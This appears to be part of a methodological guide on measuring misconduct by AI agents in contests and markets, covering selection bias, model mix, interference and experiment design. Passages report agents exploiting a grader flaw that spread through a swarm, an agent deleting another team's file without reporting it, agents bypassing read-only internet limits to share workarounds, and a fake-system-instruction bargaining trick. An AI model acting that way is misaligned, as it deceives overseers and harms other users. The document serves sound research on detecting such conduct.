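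Wrong labels also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that 20% of autonomous agents cheat in a contest and 5% of the others do, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and labeling errors are unrelated to cheating, the group labeled autonomous would have a cheating rate of about 11% and the other group about 5.3%. The difference would shrink to less than 6 points, and a small study could miss it.

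An organizer could estimate the test's error rates by entering its own agents, having people prompt some and leaving the rest alone, and applying the test to all of them. The estimates' accuracy would depend on how closely this prompting matched that of real operators, who may prompt their agents in ways the organizer didn't think of.

### Controlling intervention instead of detecting it

Organizers can avoid most of this guesswork by controlling how people can intervene. The most thorough method is to collect every scaffold before the contest and run the agents themselves, as the Concordia and MIT organizers did. This keeps people out during play as long as the scaffolds can't reach a person through an outside server. But entrants still write the standing instructions, and they can try many scaffolds in private before submitting one. Unless the organizer checks identities, one person can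 also enter under several names. Some operators will stay away because they don't want to hand over a scaffold that makes them money.

If operators run their own agents, the organizer can require signed logs. The agent's software signs each entry with a secret key, so anyone can later check whether the entry has been altered. If each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, they can detect a deletion from the middle of the log too. But an operator who has the key can sign a message typed by hand, so a signature doesn't prove that the agent wrote the entry.

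Evidence from the model's provider is harder to fake. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) explain in *VET Your Agent* that the person hosting an agent can, among other things, swap the model, change its inputs, and invent or suppress outputs without being noticed. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their remedy uses "Web Proofs," notarized records of the connection between the agent and the provider, which let an outsider check that a response came from the provider's server. They built a trading agent that produces a proof for every decision.

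Such a proof covers only the outputs the operator submits. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still delay or suppress results. An operator could ask the model the same question ten times and submit only the answer it liked, with a valid proof attached. The method also lets operators keep their prompts secret, which protects their business but could hide an instruction to cheat. For alignment research, operators would have to show their prompts at least to the organizer.

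A third approach is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. The hardware can produce a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that specific unmodified code is running there (*AI Identity*, 2026). An operator could use the attestation to prove that nobody altered the scaffold during the contest.

What an attestation proves depends on which code it covers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that attests a public safety filter around an agent while keeping the agent secret. A user can confirm that the filter ran but learns nothing about the agent's instructions. Attested code can also relay messages that a person typed, if its author wrote it to accept outside input. The operator may also have run twenty attested copies and reported only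 the best one.

None of these methods removes the operator's standing instructions, because an agent has to get its goal from someone. But an organizer can at least require operators to submit a copy of them. If an agent cheats, a researcher could then run the same model many times in the same situation, half the time with the operator's instructions and half with a plain description of the task. If the cheating largely disappeared under the plain description, the operator's wording was probably responsible. If it continued at the same rate, the operator's wording wasn't needed to produce it, and the model would be a much more likely source.

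## Who enters and which models they run

Even if an organizer could trace every act in a contest to the model behind it, the contest would include only agents whose operators chose to enter. Researchers call this *self-selection*, and the operators' reasons for entering or staying out may be connected to the conduct under study. Operators also choose which agent to send and when to quit, and all three choices can change the rate of misconduct that an observer sees.

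### Who signs up

Suppose 1,000 people each run one bargaining agent. In this group, 900 people use their agents for routine purchases, and those agents lie about price limits in 2% of negotiations. The other 100 have tuned their agents to win, and those agents lie in 20% of negotiations. If all the agents negotiate equally often, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Now someone announces a contest with a $10,000 prize. Only 5% of the first group enters (45 people), but half of the second group does (50 people). The rate of lying in the contest is (45 × 2% + 50 × 20%) ÷ 95, or about 11.5%. That is about three times the rate among bargaining agents in general, although no agent lies more often in the contest than outside it. A contest with 95,000 entrants in the same proportions would have the same rate, but its smaller margin of error would make the figure look more trustworthy.

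The bias can also run the other way. Someone whose agent makes money by deceiving people has reason to avoid a contest in which the organizer logs every message. A company whose purchasing agent handles millions of dollars has little reason to enter for $10,000, whether its agent is honest or not. Without information about the operators who stayed away, a researcher can't tell whether the contest's rate is higher or lower than the rate among agents in ordinary use.

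Contest results are also a poor sample of any one model's behavior, because operators choose models and write prompts to win. Two models with identical tendencies could have very different records if one is cheap and popular with hobbyists while the other attracts people who enter contests for a living. Anthropic avoided this problem in two of Project Deal's markets by assigning models at random.

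### Agents that leave

Operators also choose when to stop competing. In the MIT negotiation competition, 97 of the 254 people in the preliminary round did not return for the final, and 40 people entered only the final. The two rounds therefore had noticeably different groups of participants.

Moltbook lost agents much faster. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li's timing test labeled 629 agents autonomous in the first ten days of data. When Li extended the data to fourteen days, 474 of them (75.4%) had posted nothing more. In those four extra days, 37,130 new agents appeared, about two thirds of all the agents in the final data. The overall share of agents labeled autonomous barely changed, because two effects nearly canceled out. The longer records lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points, since some agents that had looked regular turned out not to be, and the new agents raised it by 4.6 points.

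Li suggests that many of the vanished agents were trials that their owners abandoned. Agents labeled autonomous typically posted about 11 times a day, so several days of silence probably means that most had stopped. Some may have stopped only because their owners didn't log them back in after the site's outage. The 75.4% alone doesn't show that autonomous agents quit more readily than others, because that would require the same figure for agents with irregular timing.

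Departures on this scale can create an apparent trend even when no agent changes its behavior. In a hypothetical contest with 100 agents, half cheat in 10% of their games and half in 30%, so the overall rate in the first week is 20%. Forty of the more honest agents then quit because they lose too often. In the second week the overall rate is (10 × 10% + 50 × 30%) ÷ 60, or about 27%. An observer might conclude that the agents had learned to cheat, although the 60 that stayed had cheated at the same rate in the first week.

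Following the same agents over time removes the false trend, but it doesn't show how the departed agents would have behaved. Suppose a contest loses 75.4% of its agents, as Li's group did, and 10% of those that remain cheat in the final round. The rate for the original field would have been about 2.5% (0.246 × 10%) if none of the departed agents would have cheated, and about 78% (2.5% + 75.4%) if all of them would have. The true rate is probably not near either extreme, but the data alone can't rule them out. An organizer can narrow the range by paying operators to finish, or by collecting every scaffold at the start and running the abandoned agents itself.

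### Which agents people hear about

Observers add another selection effect by looking mostly at winners. Suppose 20 of the 200 agents in a contest cheat. If each cheater has a one-in-five chance of reaching the top ten and each honest agent has a one-in-thirty chance, the top ten will contain four cheaters on average. Someone who reads only the top ten's logs will, on average, find cheating in 40% of them, although only 10% of all the agents cheated.

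Attention on Moltbook was even more selective. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites a crawl of nearly 100,000 posts in which the Gini coefficient for upvotes, a measure of inequality, was 0.979. The coefficient runs from 0, when every post gets the same number of upvotes, to nearly 1, when one post gets them all. Li also found that posts on topics suggested by the site's instructions for agents, such as how an agent had helped its human, averaged about 38 upvotes, compared with about 8 for other posts. The site's designers had therefore influenced some of the posts that readers took as typical of agents.

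The selection of posts shared outside the site was worse. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

### How the model mix changes the total

The *model mix* of a contest is the share of its agents that run on each underlying model. If every agent plays equally often, the overall rate of misconduct is

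R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where s is a model's share of the agents and r is the rate at which agents on that model misbehave. The total can change because the models behave differently or because operators switch models, and R alone can't show which happened.

Recent tests suggest how large the effect of switching could be. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without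 reporting it.

Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. In a hypothetical contest, these are the only two models, and each cheats at its rate in the tracker.

| Season | GPT-6.2 Astra's share | Gemini 3.8 Flash's share | Overall rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 62.8% = 13.2% |
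| Second | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.8% + 0.4 × 62.8% = 25.6% |

Cheating nearly doubles although neither model has changed. A price cut on the second model alone could cause this. If the organizer had also raised the prize between the two seasons, people might easily blame the larger prize.

The total can even rise while every model improves. Suppose that by the second season Astra's rate has fallen to 0.4% and Flash's to 50%. The total is then 0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 20.2%, still 7 points above the first season. Anyone who knows the shares and rates for both seasons can split the change into two parts:

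change in total = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate)

Here the switch to Flash added about 11.2 points and the improvement in the two models removed about 4.1.

### Why a model has no single rate

The example uses the two most extreme models in the tracker, so most contests would probably show smaller shifts, especially if entrants used models with similar records. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measured cheating, in cybersecurity tests where a model must find a hidden string of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, from 475 runs each. If a contest moved from 80% Opus and 20% GPT-5.4 to a 60/40 split, cheating would rise only from 10.1% to 11.1%.

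Those rates are uncertain. UK AISI used a language model to search the logs for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the model may have missed some cases. Gray Swan's test also has wide intervals. For example, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

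A more basic difficulty is that r depends on the prompt the operator writes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A contest whose operators all added such a warning could therefore look far more honest with no change in its mix of models. For four models, however, a prompt against cheating increased it.

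The rate can also depend on the other agents present. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly cheat after seeing a teammate do so. The formula still describes the total correctly, but a researcher can't assume that a value of r measured in a laboratory test holds in the contest.

### What the total can reveal when the shares are unknown

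If nobody knows which models entered, the contest total could be anywhere from 0.8% to 62.8%, based on the tracker rates. Partial information narrows this range considerably. Suppose half the operators declare that they use GPT-6.2 Astra, another 20% declare Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan measured at 8.0%, and the remaining 30% don't answer. The declared agents contribute 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 8.0% = 2.0 percentage points. The others contribute between 0.3 × 0.8% and 0.3 × 62.8%, so the total should be between about 2.2% and 20.8%.

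An observed rate of 15% would fall inside that range, and the hidden models alone could account for it. A rate of 25% would fall outside it, so if the declarations were true and the hidden models were among the 20 that Gray Swan tested, at least some models must have cheated more in the contest than in the tests. The organizer would then have reason to look at the prompts, the prize or the rules.

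A researcher who knows each model's share of the agents, but not which agent used which model, can still limit the range of each model's cheating rate. If a model has share s and the overall cheating rate is R, the model's own rate can't exceed R ÷ s. With an overall rate of 13.2%, a model that runs 60% of the agents can cheat at most 22% of the time, since it would then account for all the cheating. For a model with a 20% share, the limit is a much less useful 66%. The lower limit for both is zero, because agents on other models could have done all the cheating.

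### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Researchers don't have to guess about agents they enter themselves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. Each agent ran every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in total. In each session, the agent had to read the feed, comment on posts that interested it and publish its own post if it had anything to say.

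The control agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default settings. Four others differed from it in their personality file. "Oracle," for example, had instructions to speak rarely but with certainty, and "Contrarian" was set up to argue. Another four kept the default personality but ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus. The last four had different operating rules, which combined high or low autonomy with full memory or none.

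| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Contradicting phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |
| Control | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality was the strongest influence. Their numbers are consistent with this, but they depend on which personalities the researchers wrote. An agent told to say little will do so, and milder personalities would have produced a narrower range. The study shows that an operator can greatly change an agent's style without changing its model, but it can't show how much personality and model each contribute to the variation among ordinary Moltbook agents.

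The main limitation is that the study ran only one agent per condition. "Ghost," the agent with low autonomy and no memory, joined 11 communities, compared with the control's 8, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits. But two identical copies of the control might also have differed by three communities, depending on which posts they saw first. Four hundred sessions from one agent don't rule this out, because most agents remembered their earlier sessions and people replied to what the agents had posted before. To measure that variation, the researchers would have needed to run several copies of each agent.

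The comparisons with the control are also flawed because the agents were woken with different messages. The control was told to act according to its personality file, while the four agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform, so they differed from the control in both model and instructions. The agents with changed operating rules received a third message, which told them to follow their rules. All four of these agents contradicted others less than the control did, and either the rules or the message could be the reason. Comparisons among the four models are safer, although GPT-5.4 and Qwen could hold less text in view than the two Claude models before the software summarized it.

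None of the measures concerns safety. For example, the count of contradictions includes every "but" and "however," so an agent with a high count may be quarrelsome or just careful, and neither is misconduct. The study is still a useful template for safety research, because the researchers knew exactly which model every agent ran on and what it had been told. They could have given the same thirteen agents a chance to reveal a secret or break one of the site's rules.

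The Sonnet and GPT-5.4 agents posted only in the general forum, while the Opus and Qwen agents posted in five and six communities, respectively. If other agents on those models behaved the same way, a researcher who sampled agents from a live platform's philosophy forum would find a different mix of models from one who sampled its front page.

### Asking operators, and checking the answers

The easiest way to learn which models the agents run is to require operators to declare them. A useful declaration lists every model the agent can call and gives the exact versions, since releases with similar names can behave very differently. Operators may want to hide a model that gives them an advantage, so the organizer should keep declarations secret until the contest ends. Some operators will make honest mistakes, for example because they use a service that sends each request to whichever model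 is cheapest at the time. Others will switch models halfway through, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

Random checks can keep most operators honest when they declare which model they run. Suppose the organizer picks 50 agents at random, asks their operators for notarized records from the model's provider, and finds that all 50 match. If 6% of declarations were false, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The organizer can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 6%. The check is less likely to catch operators who use a second model only at certain moments, because they can submit records from the first.

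### Identifying a model from its output

When operators won't say which model they use, a researcher can try to infer it. One method collects text from known models, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to an agent's messages. Another sends the agent questions that different models tend to answer differently. Both methods are less reliable on agents, because the scaffold also affects the output. The nine agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash had average output lengths from 9 to 261 words, a much wider range than their four agents on other models. A good classifier uses subtler features than length, but its accuracy on plain chat answers may still be a poor guide to its accuracy on agents with elaborate prompts.

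An operator who wants to hide which model an agent runs can tell the agent to ignore odd questions or have a second model rewrite every message. A model released during the contest would be missing from the classifier's training data, so the classifier might mistake it for a similar older model. In a market where agents only submit buy and sell orders, there may be almost no text to classify.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the record of a well-behaved model. In the contest with 80% Astra and 20% Flash, a classifier that identifies each model correctly 90% of the time would label 740 of every 1,000 agents as Astra, including 20 that are actually Flash. The 720 real Astra agents cheat 0.8% of the time and the 20 Flash agents 62.8% of the time, so the group's rate would be about 2.5%, three times Astra's true rate. The group labeled Flash would contain 180 Flash agents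 and 80 Astra agents, and its rate would be about 44% instead of 62.8%. Flash would still have the higher rate, but the 20 mislabeled agents would make it look as if Astra cheats in more than 1% of games.

### Sending requests through the organizer

An organizer can learn more by routing every agent's model requests through its own server. The server records which model answered and when, so the organizer knows the mix of models at every stage of the contest. The organizer can also hide the models' names from entrants or assign entrants models at random.

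Gray Swan has done something similar in contests where entrants try to make AI systems misbehave. In a challenge it ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models without knowing which was which (Gray Swan, 2025). They competed for $171,800 in prizes and succeeded about 62,000 times. In a later challenge, which ended in November 2026, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan could publish a rate for each model because it knew which one had answered each attempt. The overall rate depends partly on how many attempts each model received. Hiding the names kept participants from choosing targets by reputation, though they could still have guessed some models from their answers.

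In contests between agents, this arrangement places more demands on entrants. Operators have to let the organizer see their prompts, and those who run a modified model on their own computers have to give the organizer the model or stay out. Someone also has to pay for the requests. The organizer can see only the requests that pass through the server, so an operator could send routine requests to the approved model and use another model for important decisions, unless the organizer also runs the scaffold and blocks outside connections.

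### Reference agents

A *reference agent* is an agent the organizer enters as a fixed point of comparison. The baseline agent that ARIA plans for its arena is one example, and the control agent on Moltbook served much the same purpose. Entering an unchanged reference agent every season can help the organizer explain changes among the other agents.

| Rate of cheating in the field | Reference agent's rate | Most likely explanation |
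|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | Operators brought different models or scaffolds |
| Rises | Rises | The tasks, rules or opponents changed |
| Stays the same | Rises | Conditions encouraged cheating, but the field changed in a way that offset it |

These explanations assume that the reference agent responds to new conditions roughly as other agents do. A single agent with a cautious prompt may follow the rules under pressure that makes half of the other agents cheat. The organizer could instead enter several reference agents that share a scaffold but run on the most popular models. The differences between their rates would show how the models compare under the contest's conditions, at least with that scaffold.

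The organizer also needs enough games. If a reference agent cheats in 5 of 100 independent games, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a rise to 8% the next season could easily be chance. Running many copies gives more data but makes the organizer's own agents a large part of the contest, and rivals may learn to recognize and exploit them. Providers can also retire the reference model or change it without renaming it. The organizer can avoid this by storing and running an open-weight model, but that model may soon be much weaker than its opponents.

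### Reweighting to another population

Once the organizer knows the model mix, a researcher can adjust the results to reflect a different population of agents. *Reweighting* counts each agent more or less heavily so that each model's share matches its share in that population. Suppose a contest had 60 agents on Astra and 40 on Flash, with cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8%, or 25.6% overall. If a survey of businesses shows that 90% of their agents run on Astra and 10% on Flash, each Astra agent gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and each Flash agent a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The adjusted rate is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 62.8%, or 7.0%.

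The adjustment makes the estimate somewhat less precise. A common measure of the remaining information is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100² ÷ (60 × 1.5² + 40 × 0.25²), or about 73, so the 100 agents provide about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly when a contest has very few agents of a kind that is common in the target population.

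The 7.0% figure is right only if a business's Astra agent behaves like a contest entrant's Astra agent. That is doubtful, because the entrant tuned the scaffold to win a prize and the business may have told its agent to avoid legal trouble. A researcher can also weight by features of the scaffold, such as whether the prompt forbids deception, but the groups soon become too small. Ten models, five kinds of instruction and four levels of tool access make 200 combinations, so a contest with 500 agents would average 2.5 agents per combination and leave many combinations empty. If no bank enters its purchasing agent, for example, weighting can't correct for the gap, because the researcher has no such agent to count more heavily.

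## When agents influence one another

Reweighting a contest's results assumes that each agent would have behaved the same way regardless of which other agents entered. The usual analysis of an experiment similarly assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's behavior, and List includes this assumption among the requirements for internal validity. *Interference* is a violation of this assumption.

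With interference, an agent has more than two possible outcomes, because its behavior can also depend on which other agents got the treatment. In a contest of 200 agents, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to choose which agents receive a notice, and an agent could in principle behave differently under each.

Agents in contests and markets can affect one another in many ways. An agent that buys raises the price for the next buyer. An agent that receives a notice can quote it to its opponents. If an agent finds a winning trick, its rivals may copy it. Rivalry can also spread misconduct, because an honest agent that keeps losing to cheaters has a reason to start cheating.

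### A warning that protects everyone

Suppose the organizer of the student's bargaining contest wants to know whether a warning protects agents against the Inject+Voss trick, the fake system instruction that gets opponents to list their best offers. The organizer warns a random half of the agents. The trick works on 80% of unwarned agents and 10% of warned ones. Agents that use the trick can't tell who got the warning, but they notice that the trick fails more often and try it less.

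| Agents warned | Negotiations in which the opponent tries the trick | Rate at which warned agents reveal their offers | Rate for unwarned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 50% × 80% = 40% |
| Half | 20% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| All | 5% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | – |

Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 14 percentage points, but warning everyone would lower the rate from 40% to 0.5%, a fall of 39.5 points. The comparison misses almost two thirds of this fall because the warning also protected the agents that never saw it. The random assignment worked properly, but the comparison measures only what the warning does for one agent when half the others have it too.

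Interference can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. Holtz and Aral (2020) cite an email marketing experiment on eBay in which a simple comparison overstated the effect about twofold. If an email leads some people to buy items that others would have bought, purchases rise in the group that got the email and fall in the other, and the comparison counts both changes. A bargaining tip given to half the agents would have its effect overstated in the same way if those agents used it to take money from the other half.

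*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which behavior affects connected peers, from competitive spillovers, in which a change for one participant affects its rivals. Social spillovers usually push both groups in an experiment in the same direction, so comparing them understates the effect, while competitive spillovers usually push the groups apart. A contest between agents can have both, and the organizer may not know in advance which is larger.

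### One flaw among 100 agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), from Google DeepMind, shows how quickly misconduct can spread between agents. The researchers originally wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. They gave 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

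Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but could post on a public board, message other agents privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted solution. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass the checks would be detected and earn no credit. Only the automated grader enforced this ban, as Constantin (2026) points out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*.

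In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it get credit without a real proof. The flaw spread through the library and later through private messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had received credit for the remaining 34 problems. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' breakdown of the agents:

| Group | Share of agents | Response to the flaw |
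|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of it |

The converts are the clearest example of interference. A problem left the pool once any agent got credit for it, so honest agents lost work in progress to rivals that had cheated. Some agents also saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff. Vaid's causal test supports this explanation, because agents in it mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so.

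The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody monitored it. One agent filed reports demanding disqualifications and then stopped proving theorems in protest. Another complained on the public board. Agents could not dispute an accepted proof or remove it from the library, so these objections did not stop the cheating. Some converts both used the flaw and reported it, so the line between cheating and reporting was less clear than it appears in the table.

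The 14% of agents that cheated produced 48% of the credited solutions (34 of 71) and made up 37% of the agents that knew about the flaw (14 of 38). Researchers can't apply these rates to other populations, because this was one run of one model in a closed setting, and the problems ran out before most of the agents had to decide whether to cheat. If the first agent had not found the flaw, there might have been no cheating. With 700 problems instead of 71, many more agents would probably have learned of the flaw. One agent guessed that the exercise was an alignment test, which may have affected its response.

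### Buying cascades in a live market

The agents in DX Terminal Pro could not message one another, but on March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. Barton and colleagues explain that all the agents read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw.

At the peak, agents made 441 purchases of FEET in one minute. Each agent took about 12 to 15 turns an hour, so if turns were evenly spread, roughly 690 to 860 agents acted in that minute and at least half of them bought FEET. Normally, even agents with the activity slider at its highest setting traded on only 16.8% of their turns.

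Selling spread the same way. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, agents made 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

These figures don't show how much of the buying came from influence. The agents shared a model and most of a prompt, so many might have bought FEET without seeing the others' trades. Economists call the difficulty of separating influence from shared conditions the reflection problem. Barton and colleagues do not isolate a cause, but they suspect that the shared model, prompt and market data all amplified the cascades. The laboratory could have tested the role of influence by hiding recent trading volume from a random set of agents, although the other agents' trades would still have affected the price they saw.

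The agents' portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two agents, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number that either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of this increase may be mechanical, because the market periodically eliminated its weakest token, leaving agents fewer to choose from.

### How much 200 agents are worth

When agents influence one another, a sample of their outcomes contains less information than the same number of independent outcomes. The loss is easiest to calculate when the organizer divides a contest into *heats*, separate copies whose agents interact only with each other. Suppose there are n agents in heats of m. Each agent's outcome has variance σ², and the outcomes of any two agents in the same heat have correlation r.

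The variance of a heat's total has two parts. The m agents contribute mσ², and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of agents contribute rσ² each:

variance of a heat's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the heat's average. The contest has n/m independent heats, so dividing again by n/m gives the variance of the overall average:

variance of the overall average = σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ n

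With independent agents, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The sample is therefore worth

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

If 200 agents compete in ten heats of 20, and the correlation between agents in the same heat (r) is 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30. If 20% of the agents cheat, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with the 5.5 points a researcher would get by treating all 200 as independent.

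A correlation of 0.3 is plausible when cheating depends on finding a flaw. Suppose agents find one in half of the heats, 46% of the agents in those heats use it, and no agent cheats in the other heats. The correlation between agents in the same heat is then about 0.3, even if they decide independently once they know about the flaw.

Adding agents to existing heats helps very little. The table keeps r at 0.3, though in practice r might change with the size of the heats.

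| Design | Total agents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heats of 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 heats of 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 heats of 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 40 heats of 5 | 200 | 91 |

A heat of any size counts as at most 1/r independent agents, or 3.3 here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of agents and allows the correlation to fall as a team grows, which would raise this limit. DeepMind's 100 agents formed a single heat, so nobody can estimate r from them.

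In the successor to DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues found that intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depended on the same market movements. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the fleet's 6,400 closed positions gave about as much information as 6,400 ÷ 2.5², or roughly 1,000, independent ones.

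Other measured correlations are smaller than 0.3. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for people taught at the same site or in the same program. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran groups of eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of conversation about a budget, with a short personality questionnaire before and after. Correlations within groups ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At 0.129, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

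Zheng and colleagues found that copies that talked with other agents changed their questionnaire answers much more than copies with the same instructions but no conversations. However, copies that wrote privately for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of this extra change, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra change may therefore have come from having a long history rather than from other agents. Agents can also change without becoming more alike. The questionnaire didn't measure misconduct, which might spread more readily than a personality trait.

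### Copies that share errors without meeting

Agents that run separately are still not fully independent if they are copies of one model. If that model misreads a contest rule, its copies will tend to misread it in every heat. An organizer who runs 1,000 copies in 1,000 heats can measure that model's error rate very precisely, but the results cover only one model.

Adding other models helps less when they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent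 forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, whose questions may have been easier or harder.

Forecasting errors may not predict whether agents misbehave in the same ways. In Gray Swan's tests, models differed greatly in how often they cheated. But a contest in which most agents run on two or three models gives little evidence about models in general, even if thousands of agents take part.

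### Randomizing whole heats

An organizer can avoid much of the bias from interference by giving every agent in a heat the same treatment. In the bargaining contest, the organizer would warn every agent in a random half of the heats and none in the rest. Agents would reveal their offers in 0.5% of negotiations in the warned heats and 40% in the others, so the organizer would measure the full effect of 39.5 percentage points.

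Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested this approach on Airbnb, where hosts compete for guests. They grouped similar listings into clusters and studied a fee increase for hosts. They assigned the increase listing by listing in a random quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest. The listing-by-listing comparison gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, and randomizing by cluster reduced that estimate by 19.76%. Some guests who avoided listings with higher fees probably booked nearby listings without them, which widened the gap between the two groups in the listing-by-listing comparison.

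The real share of interference was probably higher, since guests could still choose between listings in different clusters. Contest heats can be more isolated than this, but information can still pass between them. An operator with agents in several heats may use what it learns in one to change its agents in another, and the agents may find their own ways to communicate. Clark describes an incident in June 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet but found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Agents in separate heats could use an outside site to share information in the same way.

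The other weakness is a loss of precision, because ten heats provide only ten random assignments, however many agents they contain. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing by cluster makes real effects much harder to detect. Smaller heats allow more assignments, but they may not behave like the full market, since five traders can't reproduce a rush of 1,544 buyers.

### Alternating a rule over time

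Some markets can't be split because all the buyers and sellers need to trade in one place. The organizer can instead turn a rule on and off for the whole market at random times, a design called a *switchback*. Every agent faces the same rule at the same time, so treated and untreated agents never compete. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies from around 1940 that fed the same dairy cows different diets in turn.

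The main danger is that one period affects the next. Hu and Wager give the example of a ride service that alternates between two ways of assigning drivers. One always sends the nearest driver, and the other keeps drivers where the service will need them later. Right after a switch, the nearest-driver rule does unusually well because the other rule has left the drivers in good positions. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of planning ahead.

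A common remedy is to discard the data from a burn-in period just after each switch. If the old rule's influence shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two hours, about 5% of it remains after six hours. Hu and Wager show that without burn-in, halving the error can require an experiment about eight times as long. With a well-chosen burn-in period, the experiment needs to be only slightly more than four times as long, which is nearly as good as if nothing had carried over.

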